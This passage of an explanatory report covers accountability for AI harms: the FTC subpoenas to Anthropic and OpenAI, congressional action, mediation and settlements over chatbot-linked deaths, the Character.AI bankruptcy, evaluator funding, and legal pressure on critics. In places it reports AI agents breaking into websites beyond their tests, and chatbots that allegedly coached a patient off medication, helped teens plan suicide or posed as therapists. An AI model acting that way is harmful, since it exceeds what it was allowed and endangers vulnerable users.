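The FTC has moved from studying chatbots to investigating developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened a new inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each subpoena, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for records on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

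The subpoenas could produce records that no reporter has seen, including the dates each company discovered its incidents. But the FTC still has to connect those incidents to a law about business practices. The operator of the Medicare portal wasn't a customer of OpenAI, and the Philadelphia police weren't customers of Anthropic. The FTC's request for marketing material suggests one possible link. A company that advertised careful testing while its agents were breaking into websites may have deceived its customers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they direct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking, but a court might not agree that existing consumer law goes that far.

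The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says that such investigations can end in civil penalties. But when a company first violates the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against it and can seek penalties only if the company breaks that order, so any money could be years away.

The FTC also plans to send demands to other organisations. If these include testing firms or evaluators, an intermediary could have to answer a subpoena about a developer that gave it access. Organisations that hold confidential records or the names of sources should ask a lawyer now what they would have to hand over.

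### How cases stall

Some cases stall because the official has no power over the company. An intermediary can often find this out in one phone call by asking the official's lawyer which law applies and which documents the official can demand under it. If the lawyer can't answer, the official may still write a letter or refer the case, but nobody should tell a victim that an investigation is under way.

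Secrecy can stall a case even when an official has the power to pursue it. Investigators have good reasons to keep quiet, since a company that learns too much may prepare its witnesses, and one that did nothing wrong shouldn't suffer for having been investigated. But the person who supplied the evidence can't tell a slow investigation from an abandoned one, so she should avoid promising to stay silent until the official has finished. An agreement to hold a story for 60 days gives investigators time to secure documents and leaves the reporter free to publish if nothing happens.

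Politicians can also use a case for their own purposes. On election night in November 2026, a user of X suggested "televised trials" of technology executives. Senator Markey, who had pressed Meta about its chatbots, replied that Democrats would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". He was joking, but a company could quote the joke to argue that his party had made up its mind before seeing the evidence. Republicans face similar doubts when a case helps them in a campaign. The letter from the 44 attorneys general was harder to dismiss because officials of both parties had signed it. An intermediary can give the same evidence to one official from each party and tell both that she has done so.

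Officials also leave or lose their powers. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship and the power to call hearings. Democrats also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Paxton's investigation of Meta will pass to a successor from the other party, who may drop it or pursue it harder. Career lawyers and investigators often stay when their boss goes, so it helps to know them by name and make sure they have the whole file.

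### The House caucus and the next Congress

On 19 November 2026, US Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they co-chair. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans, which Smalley (2026) considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to bring developers, outside experts and officials together to brief Congress after a serious incident (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026).

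A caucus is a voluntary group that can't issue subpoenas, so developers can decline its invitations and members will hear only from those who accept. The caucus may still be the quickest way for an outside researcher to reach legislators of both parties, including members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI. Moran also wrote a bill that would make developers report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a law would make the caucus less dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

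Beyer and nine colleagues from both parties had complained about that dependence in a September letter to House leaders, saying the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* notes that the House was about to recess until after the elections, and the House ended up leaving a day early.

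Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and that Democrats and outside groups want the agenda to include companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It isn't settled who would lead the work. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees. If several committees compete for the same witnesses, they could produce fewer findings while holding more hearings.

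Passing new laws will be harder than issuing subpoenas. A committee majority can approve a subpoena without the president's consent, but overriding his veto of a bill takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent review. It would also replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's SB 53, according to Trahan's office. That might end SB 53's public reporting channel unless the federal law created its own. Developers argue with some reason that a single national rule is easier to follow than several state ones. Trahan has since been working on a version that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte, a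 Republican, has not yet agreed to it.

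## Brokering redress between developer, affected people and regulator

An investigation can end with a penalty paid to the state and nothing for the person harmed. If that person wants money, an explanation or a safer product, someone has to persuade the developer to provide it or a court to order it. With frontier developers, that has mostly meant hiring a lawyer. Neutral mediation over harm from their models is rare, at least in public. One of the best-known attempts at mediation with a company that builds such models was between Meta and content moderators in Kenya, and it failed.

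### Four jobs that people call mediation

| Role | Who they act for | What they can offer the developer | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal go-between | Nobody in particular | A way to exchange messages | Nobody, unless the parties sign something |
| Neutral mediator | All the parties equally | Confidential talks | The parties who sign |
| Lawyer or NGO negotiating for one side | A client or group | An end to that client's claim | The client and the developer |
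| Regulator settling a case | The public | An end to the government's case | The company; harmed people usually keep their own claims |

An NGO worker who phones a developer to pass on a family's request for their son's chat log is an informal go-between. She needs no contract or training, but a court might later order her to repeat what she heard. A neutral mediator has more protection. In California, for example, what people say in a mediation generally can't be used as evidence in later court cases, though a chat log that existed beforehand still can. The mediator meets the parties together and separately and carries offers between them, but can't impose a result.

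Families can easily mistake one role for another. A state attorney general who settles with a chatbot company may get the company to change its product without getting anything for the parents whose story prompted the case.

An advocate who exposed a harm can seldom mediate the same dispute. She has already told the public what she thinks happened, so the developer has little reason to believe she is open to another account. Her sources may also have told her things she can't reveal to either side. When Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, Haley Hinkle of the children's nonprofit Fairplay welcomed "some small measure of justice" but warned against treating the settlement as an ending. A campaigner should be free to say that, but a company would then be unlikely to let her chair its next negotiation.

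The political scientist Andrew Kydd made a respectable argument for mediators who take sides. Using a model of international conflict, he argued in 2003 that a mediator who only wants peace will urge restraint whatever the facts, so neither side can rely on her warnings. A mediator who favours one side is more believable when she tells that side that its opponent won't concede any more. Similarly, an advocate may be the only person who can convince a family that an offer is the best they will get. She can do this as the family's adviser while somebody else chairs the talks.

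### Working out an agreement

The parties first need to know who may speak for the people affected. If a user has died, the claim usually belongs to the person a court recognises as the estate's representative, who may not be the relative giving interviews. Members of a group need to agree in writing what their negotiator can accept without consulting them again. If one law firm represents several families and a company offers a single sum for all of them, American professional rules require each client to agree in writing, after learning how the others would share in the deal.

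The parties don't have to agree on what caused the harm. In the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, and neither side is likely to give way on that. They could still agree on what his messages said, when he sent them and whether OpenAI's software flagged them. An expert both sides trust could then test the model, if it still exists. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after the reported death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that the model planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication. Developers should keep a working copy of a model until any dispute over it ends.

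The main remedies differ in whom they help and how easily anyone can check them.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly helps | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or explanation | The person harmed | Compare it with the agreed facts |
| Payment | The person harmed | Confirm that the money arrived |
| Product change | Other users | Test the product repeatedly, including from accounts with a false age |
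| Deletion of data | Everyone whose data the company holds | Inspect databases, backups and the list of models trained on the data |
| Monitoring | Future users | Read reports by someone the company can't dismiss |

Payment is simple to check but uncommon. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found compensation mentioned in only 6% of 1,060 recorded AI incidents. Product changes are harder to specify. A promise about one model means little once the company replaces it, so the agreement should describe how the company's models must behave. Wan's parents point out that OpenAI's public rulebook tells its models to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, a rule users can't override, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. They argue that prescription advice deserved an equally firm limit (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached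 Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). A negotiator could write that limit into a clause and have testers check it on any future model. OpenAI could object that a total ban would also block harmless questions about side effects, so the clause would have to define which advice it covered.

Deleting chat logs can hurt other victims, because a family that hasn't yet sued may need the same logs that another family wants the company to erase. One solution is to remove the logs from the company's working systems while a court or an independent custodian keeps a sealed copy. Deleting a log also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete models it had trained on users' pictures, but a frontier developer would strongly resist deleting a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

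The two sides should decide separately whether to keep each term of an agreement secret. A family may want the amount kept private, while other users need to know about a change in safeguards. The agreement should let both sides answer a regulator's questions. If only the two sides know the terms, nobody else can notice a breach, so the agreement should also name somebody to check compliance and set out what happens if the company doesn't comply.

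### The families' settlements with Character.AI and Google

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI. In October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting Character.AI, and Google had since rehired them. Google has said that Character.AI is a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its models. Character.AI is much smaller than any frontier developer, so the case only partly concerns frontier developers.

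In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case Garcia's lawyers had brought. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she let claims against Google continue. The ruling meant the defendants might have to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath.

On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the law firm Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five cases. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer at the firm, and Character.AI declined to comment. The court in Florida routinely sends civil cases to mediation, so a mediator may well have helped Garcia and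 the companies settle.

Reporters brought Setzer's death to a national audience when Garcia, his mother, sued, and they later found the settlement in the court files. Advocacy groups ran tests and applied public pressure. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers, and state attorneys general later cited that rating in court. Garcia herself joined the advocacy by testifying to Senator Hawley's subcommittee. The lawyers brought the claims that the companies eventually agreed to settle.

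The families had no final deal in January. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) quotes a request to pause Garcia's case while the parties drafted formal documents. Nine months later, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still called the agreements with the five families "preliminary settlements". The companies may have signed final versions without announcing them.

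The public doesn't know how much the companies agreed to pay or how they divided the cost. Nor does it know whether the families can speak freely about the case, or what will happen to any internal documents their lawyers obtained. No court decided whether a chatbot company is responsible for a death like Setzer's, so another family that sues will have to argue the point again.

Some of that secrecy is defensible. The families had already exposed much of their private lives, and publishing the sums could attract fraud or pressure from relatives. A company may also pay more if it can avoid setting a public price for the next claim. These reasons don't justify concealing any safety changes the settlements may contain. The best-known change came earlier, in autumn 2025, when Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. There is no public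 sign that the settlements require the company to keep that rule.

### The attorneys general and the bankruptcy

The private settlements did not bind the states. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, the day after the families' agreements became public. Several states had been investigating since Garcia's lawsuit, and they negotiated with the company over sexual content, weak age checks, privacy and chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The states and the company "could not reach agreement" before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to the states' court notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

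Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on legal expenses and the high price of computing power and staff. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company admitted its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. That admission is hard to reconcile with any claim that the families' lawsuits destroyed a healthy company.

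The bankruptcy put users' conversations up for sale. Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states asked that any buyer check users' ages properly, limit children's open-ended chats and remove characters that claim to be doctors or therapists. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. They thought the company's ban on chats for minors was inadequate because it missed children who had lied about their age, and because a buyer could reverse it.

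At the first hearing, on 14 October, Character.AI's lawyer told the court that she had heard the states' concerns "loud and clear". About three weeks later, the draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. A buyer in bankruptcy can often take assets free of earlier claims, so a safeguard missing from both the contract and the order approving the sale may be lost. The company could answer that the contract is only a draft and that a judge can add terms to the order.

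In late November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale of the chats. The only disclosed bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before Character.AI selected it as the lead bidder. The coalition said the proposed contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy commitments or users' deletion requests. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the coalition also claimed bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not seen.

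Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, made up of $24.7 million in cash and other benefits, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, excluding the chats. The judge had scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the attorneys general and a consumer data watchdog asked for another week, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

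Families who have not yet received their money could lose some of it. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which would cover 45% to 89% of those liabilities before bankruptcy costs. Secured creditors would normally be paid first. Google or an insurer may have agreed to pay the families, but the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check. A negotiator dealing with a company in financial trouble should ask for payment on signing or a guarantee from a richer defendant.

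### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits and, by early December 2026, does not appear to have announced a settlement in any of the chatbot-death cases. Some advocacy groups act as lawyers in these cases. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, including one in which it and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April. Besides damages, his parents want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone independently verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI could reasonably ask who would verify this and what result would count as safe, and a negotiated agreement would have to specify both.

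The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who were harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI to delete personal information that they say it collected unlawfully from minors. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) mentions a demand to limit the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That limit may be a sensible policy, but it has little to do with a teenager's conversations, and a company might settle the claims about children much sooner if the states negotiated the limit separately.

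OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and is committed to working with states on rules for the whole industry. It has negotiated safety terms with state officials before. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were pressing it on teenagers' safety while reviewing its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. They let the plan go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI made commitments that included reducing risks to teenagers. The officials could withhold an approval that OpenAI wanted, and families suing for damages have no such leverage. But the agreement paid the families nothing, and the officials can't use the same approval as leverage again.

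Google also faces a claim over its own model, which it can't answer by pointing to a separate company. In November 2026 a lawsuit alleged that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

### The failed talks in Kenya

Sama, an outsourcing company, employed people in Nairobi to review violent and sexual posts for Facebook. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop this work and lay them off. More than 180 moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the contractor taking over, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting from the new jobs. In June a judge provisionally found that Meta was their true employer. The dispute concerned labour law rather than an AI model's output, but frontier developers use similar contractors, and Sama had labelled disturbing text for OpenAI.

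In August 2023 the court sent the parties to mediation and gave them 21 days. The mediators were Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, and Hellen Apiyo, the acting labour commissioner. By 16 October the talks had collapsed. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of buying time and making little attempt to address the main issues. This is one side's account, and outsiders have no record of the talks to check it against.

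Meta's position in court helps explain why the talks failed. It denied employing the moderators and argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, so it may have feared that a generous offer would look like an admission. Delay also hurt Meta much less than it hurt the moderators, who had lost their income. If the talks failed, Meta would only have to return to a case it hoped to get thrown out. The mediators might have done better to begin with temporary pay and a written promise that no offer would count as accepting the court's authority.

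The moderators went back to court and asked it to hold the companies in contempt of its earlier orders. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the claims against Meta could go ahead in the country, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything. That December, their lawyers filed medical reports diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators.

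Moderators in the United States had done better. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle their class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of a large group. Facebook was based in California, so the Californian court's power over it was not in doubt. A judge also has to approve a class settlement, so anyone could read its terms.

### Standing bodies that could mediate

Several existing bodies mediate or decide disputes with companies without a full lawsuit. None of them was designed for frontier AI.

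| Body | What it can do | Main limit | Known use involving a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD National Contact Point | Offer mediation and publish a statement on a company's conduct | Can't force a company to take part or pay | A complaint against Meta over Facebook |
| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints; some can order payment | Most cover public bodies or a single industry | No public case over a model |
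| EU out-of-court dispute body | Review a platform's decision about content or an account | Decisions aren't binding | Cases against Meta and Google as platform owners |

More than 50 governments run National Contact Points, which promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. An NGO or a group of workers can complain to one that a company has ignored the guidelines, even if the company broke no law. That could help an organisation whose website an AI agent entered, or data workers whose own courts are slow. But the company can decline to take part. In 2015 the British contact point criticised the human-rights practices of Gamma International, a spyware company, after a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International. This gave campaigners an official finding to quote, but it carried no fine.

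In 2022 Amnesty International reported that the American contact point was considering a complaint against Meta by young Rohingya refugees, who wanted redress for Facebook's part in spreading hatred before the violence against their people in Myanmar. The complaint was about a social network's algorithms, not a general-purpose AI model.

Ombudsmen do very different jobs. An Australian could ask the Commonwealth Ombudsman to examine how officials handled OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, but the ombudsman has no power over OpenAI. In the Character.AI case, the bankruptcy court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman (Jolyen, 2026, *US Attorneys General Oppose Character.AI Sale of Millions of Private Chats*). That person advises the judge on how the sale would affect users' privacy, but does not represent users or negotiate payments for them.

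American bankruptcy law requires such an ombudsman, itself a limited protection, only if a company sells personal data against its own privacy policy. Character.AI's policy said that the company did not sell personal information for money, but Bot Mutiny concluded that the policy allowed transfers to a buyer. Both can be true, because many companies promise not to trade in data but reserve the right to pass it on if they sell the business.

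The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies have operated under the Digital Services Act since 2024. A user can ask one to review a platform's decision to remove a post, leave it up or suspend an account, usually for free or for a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If X rejected a woman's complaint about a Grok image, she could take the complaint to a certified body, provided one accepted cases about X. The body could recommend that X remove the image but could not award her compensation. The system covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it generally excludes private conversations with a chatbot.

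No contact point, ombudsman or EU dispute body appears to have publicly completed a mediation between a frontier developer and people harmed by one of its general-purpose models. Private mediators may have handled such cases confidentially. For now, an injured person who wants money from a frontier developer will probably need a lawyer. Someone who only wants an explanation may struggle to find anyone with the power to make the developer give one.

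An ombudsman for smaller claims could help people whose losses would not justify a lawsuit. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is one model. Banks and insurers fund it, consumers use it free, and its decision binds the company if the consumer accepts it. A similar scheme for AI could handle a wrongly closed account, a leaked photograph or the cost of cleaning up after an AI agent entered a small company's website. Developers might object to paying to investigate weak complaints, though the scheme could dismiss those early. The scheme would be poorly suited to deciding who was responsible for a death, where the evidence is complex and a family may want the company's executives to testify in public.

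## Money, legal pressure and uneven coverage

If developers paid for an ombudsman, it would have to show that their money did not sway its decisions. Evaluators, NGOs and newspapers have the same problem, because many depend on someone with an interest in their findings. Some also face lawsuits, or a government that wants them to stop. Even a reporter with secure funding and good lawyers will cover some harms far more than others.

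### Who pays for the work

METR, the evaluator with the deepest known access to frontier developers, takes no money from them. Its website lists donors including Britain's AI Security Institute and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. That limit was loose, since few organisations could lose 40% of their income without dismissing staff.

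METR still accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, which measure and charge for model use in tokens. METR doesn't give the tokens' value in its funding statement. If it published their value at list price for each company, readers could compare the gifts with METR's budget. Even if METR paid for the tokens, it would still need each company's permission to test an unreleased model.

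That need has already affected METR's work. METR admitted making concessions in its Frontier Risk Report, such as leaving out some unflattering claims, and all of them favoured the companies. A reader can therefore give more weight to METR's criticisms, which appeared in spite of this pressure, than to the absence of criticism. The companies need METR too, particularly since several promised the White House they would use outside auditors. But a company can switch to another auditor more easily than METR can replace a company like Anthropic.

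An organization that refuses money from AI companies can still have financial ties to them that a search for direct payments would miss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends some of the grants METR receives. Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of the money that the fund directs, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR names the fund openly, and there is no sign that Tallinn has influenced its reports.

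Other groups depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A large grant can free researchers from constant fundraising, but it also gives them a reason not to annoy the donor. If five NGOs with the same funder agree about a risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded separately.

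Epoch publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, but it was late to disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the test's problems did not know about the funding. Epoch revealed it in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement and admitted that it should have negotiated harder.

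Funders also influence which harms NGOs study. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, wrote a foreword to the Global Index on Responsible AI by Adams and colleagues. In it he complains that funders like himself prefer literacy campaigns and conferences, which are "measurable, fundable, and less contested", to work that challenges governments and companies. The index found activity on AI literacy in 106 countries but rules protecting workers in only 39. These figures describe what governments did, so they can't prove that donors caused the difference, though Dhar's complaint is somewhat more credible because he is a funder himself.

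The index also has a conflict of interest, because it scores Canada and Britain, and public bodies in both countries helped fund it. But it lists both among the 35 countries whose governments had used AI in ways it classifies as an unacceptable risk to rights. Checking for findings that hurt a funder is one of the better ways for an outsider to judge independence.

Some news publishers sell content to the AI companies they cover, and others are suing them. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal that the *Journal* said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI the same month. *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI over copyright since December 2023. A licensing deal might make editors gentler toward an AI company, and a lawsuit gives a newspaper's owners a reason to welcome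 bad news about the company they are suing.

The published stories show little sign of leniency toward OpenAI. The *Journal* reconstructed the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in detail, and Vox exposed its exit agreements less than two weeks before Vox's parent company announced the licensing deal. But outsiders cannot count the stories that editors chose not to assign. Most of the experts whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed for the Pulitzer Center believed that news outlets had sponsorship ties with big technology companies, but the study did not test that belief.

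Suing can also give a news company evidence that its reporters would want. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that on 5 January a federal judge upheld an order giving news organisations 20 million anonymised conversations for their copyright cases. OpenAI had asked to search the logs itself and hand over only some of them, arguing that the order gave too little weight to privacy. Its concern was fair, because most of those users have no part in the dispute and people often type details that identify them. Courts usually restrict such material to the lawsuit, so an editor should be able to show that none of it reached the newsroom.

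| Interest | Usual safeguard | What it misses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model access | Refusing fees | The need for the company's permission | The value of the credits; whether access survived a critical report |
| One large donor | Publishing a list of grants | Topics the group never took up | The donor's investments; findings that hurt the donor |
| Licensing deal or lawsuit | Separating the newsroom from the business side | Stories nobody assigned | A disclosure in each story; coverage before and after the deal |
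| Staff who may join a developer | Declaring conflicts; waiting periods | Hopes of a future job | Where former staff now work |

Disclosure is the most common safeguard and the weakest, because it informs readers of an interest without removing it. Such an interest doesn't make a finding false. If the methods and data are public, readers can judge the work directly, and the interest matters mainly for the parts they can't check.

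### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Field (2025) found in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits. On 19 August 2025, Tyler Johnston's roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal papers. Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was suing over its move away from its nonprofit origins. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had taken Musk's side early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and links to competitors. He called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure.

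A company may reasonably ask whether a rival is secretly paying its critics, and OpenAI had some reason to ask this of Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk in court. It had less reason to question The Midas Project. Johnston said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. The subpoena also went well beyond the group's funding and demanded its communications with journalists. OpenAI could have answered Kwon's question by requesting a list of donors, without exposing anyone's sources.

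The subpoena harmed The Midas Project even though nobody had accused the group of breaking a law. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to insure the group because of the news coverage. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable was another way to restrict its speech. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a larger group could have coped far more easily than one with a single employee.

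Musk later lost at trial. According to The Deep Dive's *What Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Loss Really Means*, the judge adopted a jury's advisory finding, which was apparently that he had sued too late. The subpoenas do not appear to have produced public evidence that he funded The Midas Project. They also did not silence the group, which published its complaint about OpenAI's coding model six months after being subpoenaed.

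### X's lawsuits

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later sampled Grok's images, in July 2023, after the group published research on hate speech and disinformation on the platform. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also accused CCDH of breaking the platform's terms of service by scraping, or collecting posts automatically.

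A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that civil liberties groups had urged the court to stop companies from using contract claims to punish criticism. X has a legitimate interest in controlling automated data collection, which can expose users' information, but the damages it sought were largely for advertisers' reaction to what CCDH had published. X's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

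The case against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, has gone differently. In November 2023 the group reported that large companies' ads were appearing on X beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued within days, saying the group had engineered the pairings by following only extremist accounts and big brands, then refreshing the page until the ads appeared. This is a serious objection to any claim that ordinary users often saw such pairings, but it doesn't show that the screenshots were false.

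X also sued Media Matters for defamation in Ireland. A judge in California blocked that case, but an appeals court lifted the block on 19 December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The appeals court did not decide whether the article was defamatory. Media Matters had already laid off about a dozen people in 2024 while fighting several legal battles.

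California law lets a defendant ask for early dismissal of a suit aimed at speech and recover legal costs if it wins. That law helped CCDH, but it cannot be used in a Dublin court. Before publishing about a multinational company, a group should therefore check whether its insurance covers claims abroad.

Legal pressure can also change a group's work without any public sign of it. A reader can ask whether the group has a claim pending, whether a settlement limits what it may say, and whether lawyers removed anything from a report. A reader also has reason to ask why a group has suddenly lost interest in one company.

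### The American visa bans

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped write the EU's rules for online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused "weaponized NGOs" of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. *The Courthouse Closes on Imran Ahmed* (sayerji, 2026) quotes Rubio's statement and follows the case through the court filings. Its writer is not neutral, because CCDH once named him as a leading source of vaccine misinformation, but he says that no court has vindicated either side.

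The administration's complaint fits Breton better than Ahmed. As a commissioner, Breton held public power over American companies, and Americans can reasonably object if a foreign official influences what they may read. CCDH could not fine anyone. It could publish research and urge platforms or advertisers to act, and persuading a company to remove a post is speech, even if it may be unwise.

Ahmed was the only one of the five living in the United States. He is a permanent resident, and he says his wife and child are American citizens. He sued, and within days a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. In July 2026 another judge blocked the wider policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and denying them visas. But an appeals court ruled the same month, in a different case, that such challenges must go through the immigration courts first.

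On 8 September, Judge Loretta Preska followed that ruling and dismissed Ahmed's suit, though she said he "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the protection against detention in place for five more business days so that he could appeal. Ahmed responded in *We will not be silenced* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026).

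Appeals courts disagree about whether ordinary federal judges can hear such cases. According to Khaleej Times' *Palestine activist Khalil asks top US court to hear case* (2026), Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist who also faces deportation, asked the Supreme Court on 19 October to decide. Until it does, a critical report could put a noncitizen researcher's right to live in the United States at risk, and the outcome may depend on where she sues.

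CCDH published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had generated about a month after the ban, so the pressure did not stop its work. The pressure's effect on people still deciding whether to start such work is much harder to see.

### How incidents drop out of the record

Incident databases depend mostly on press reports, and even a reported incident is missing if the editors never find the article. The number of recorded incidents is therefore roughly:

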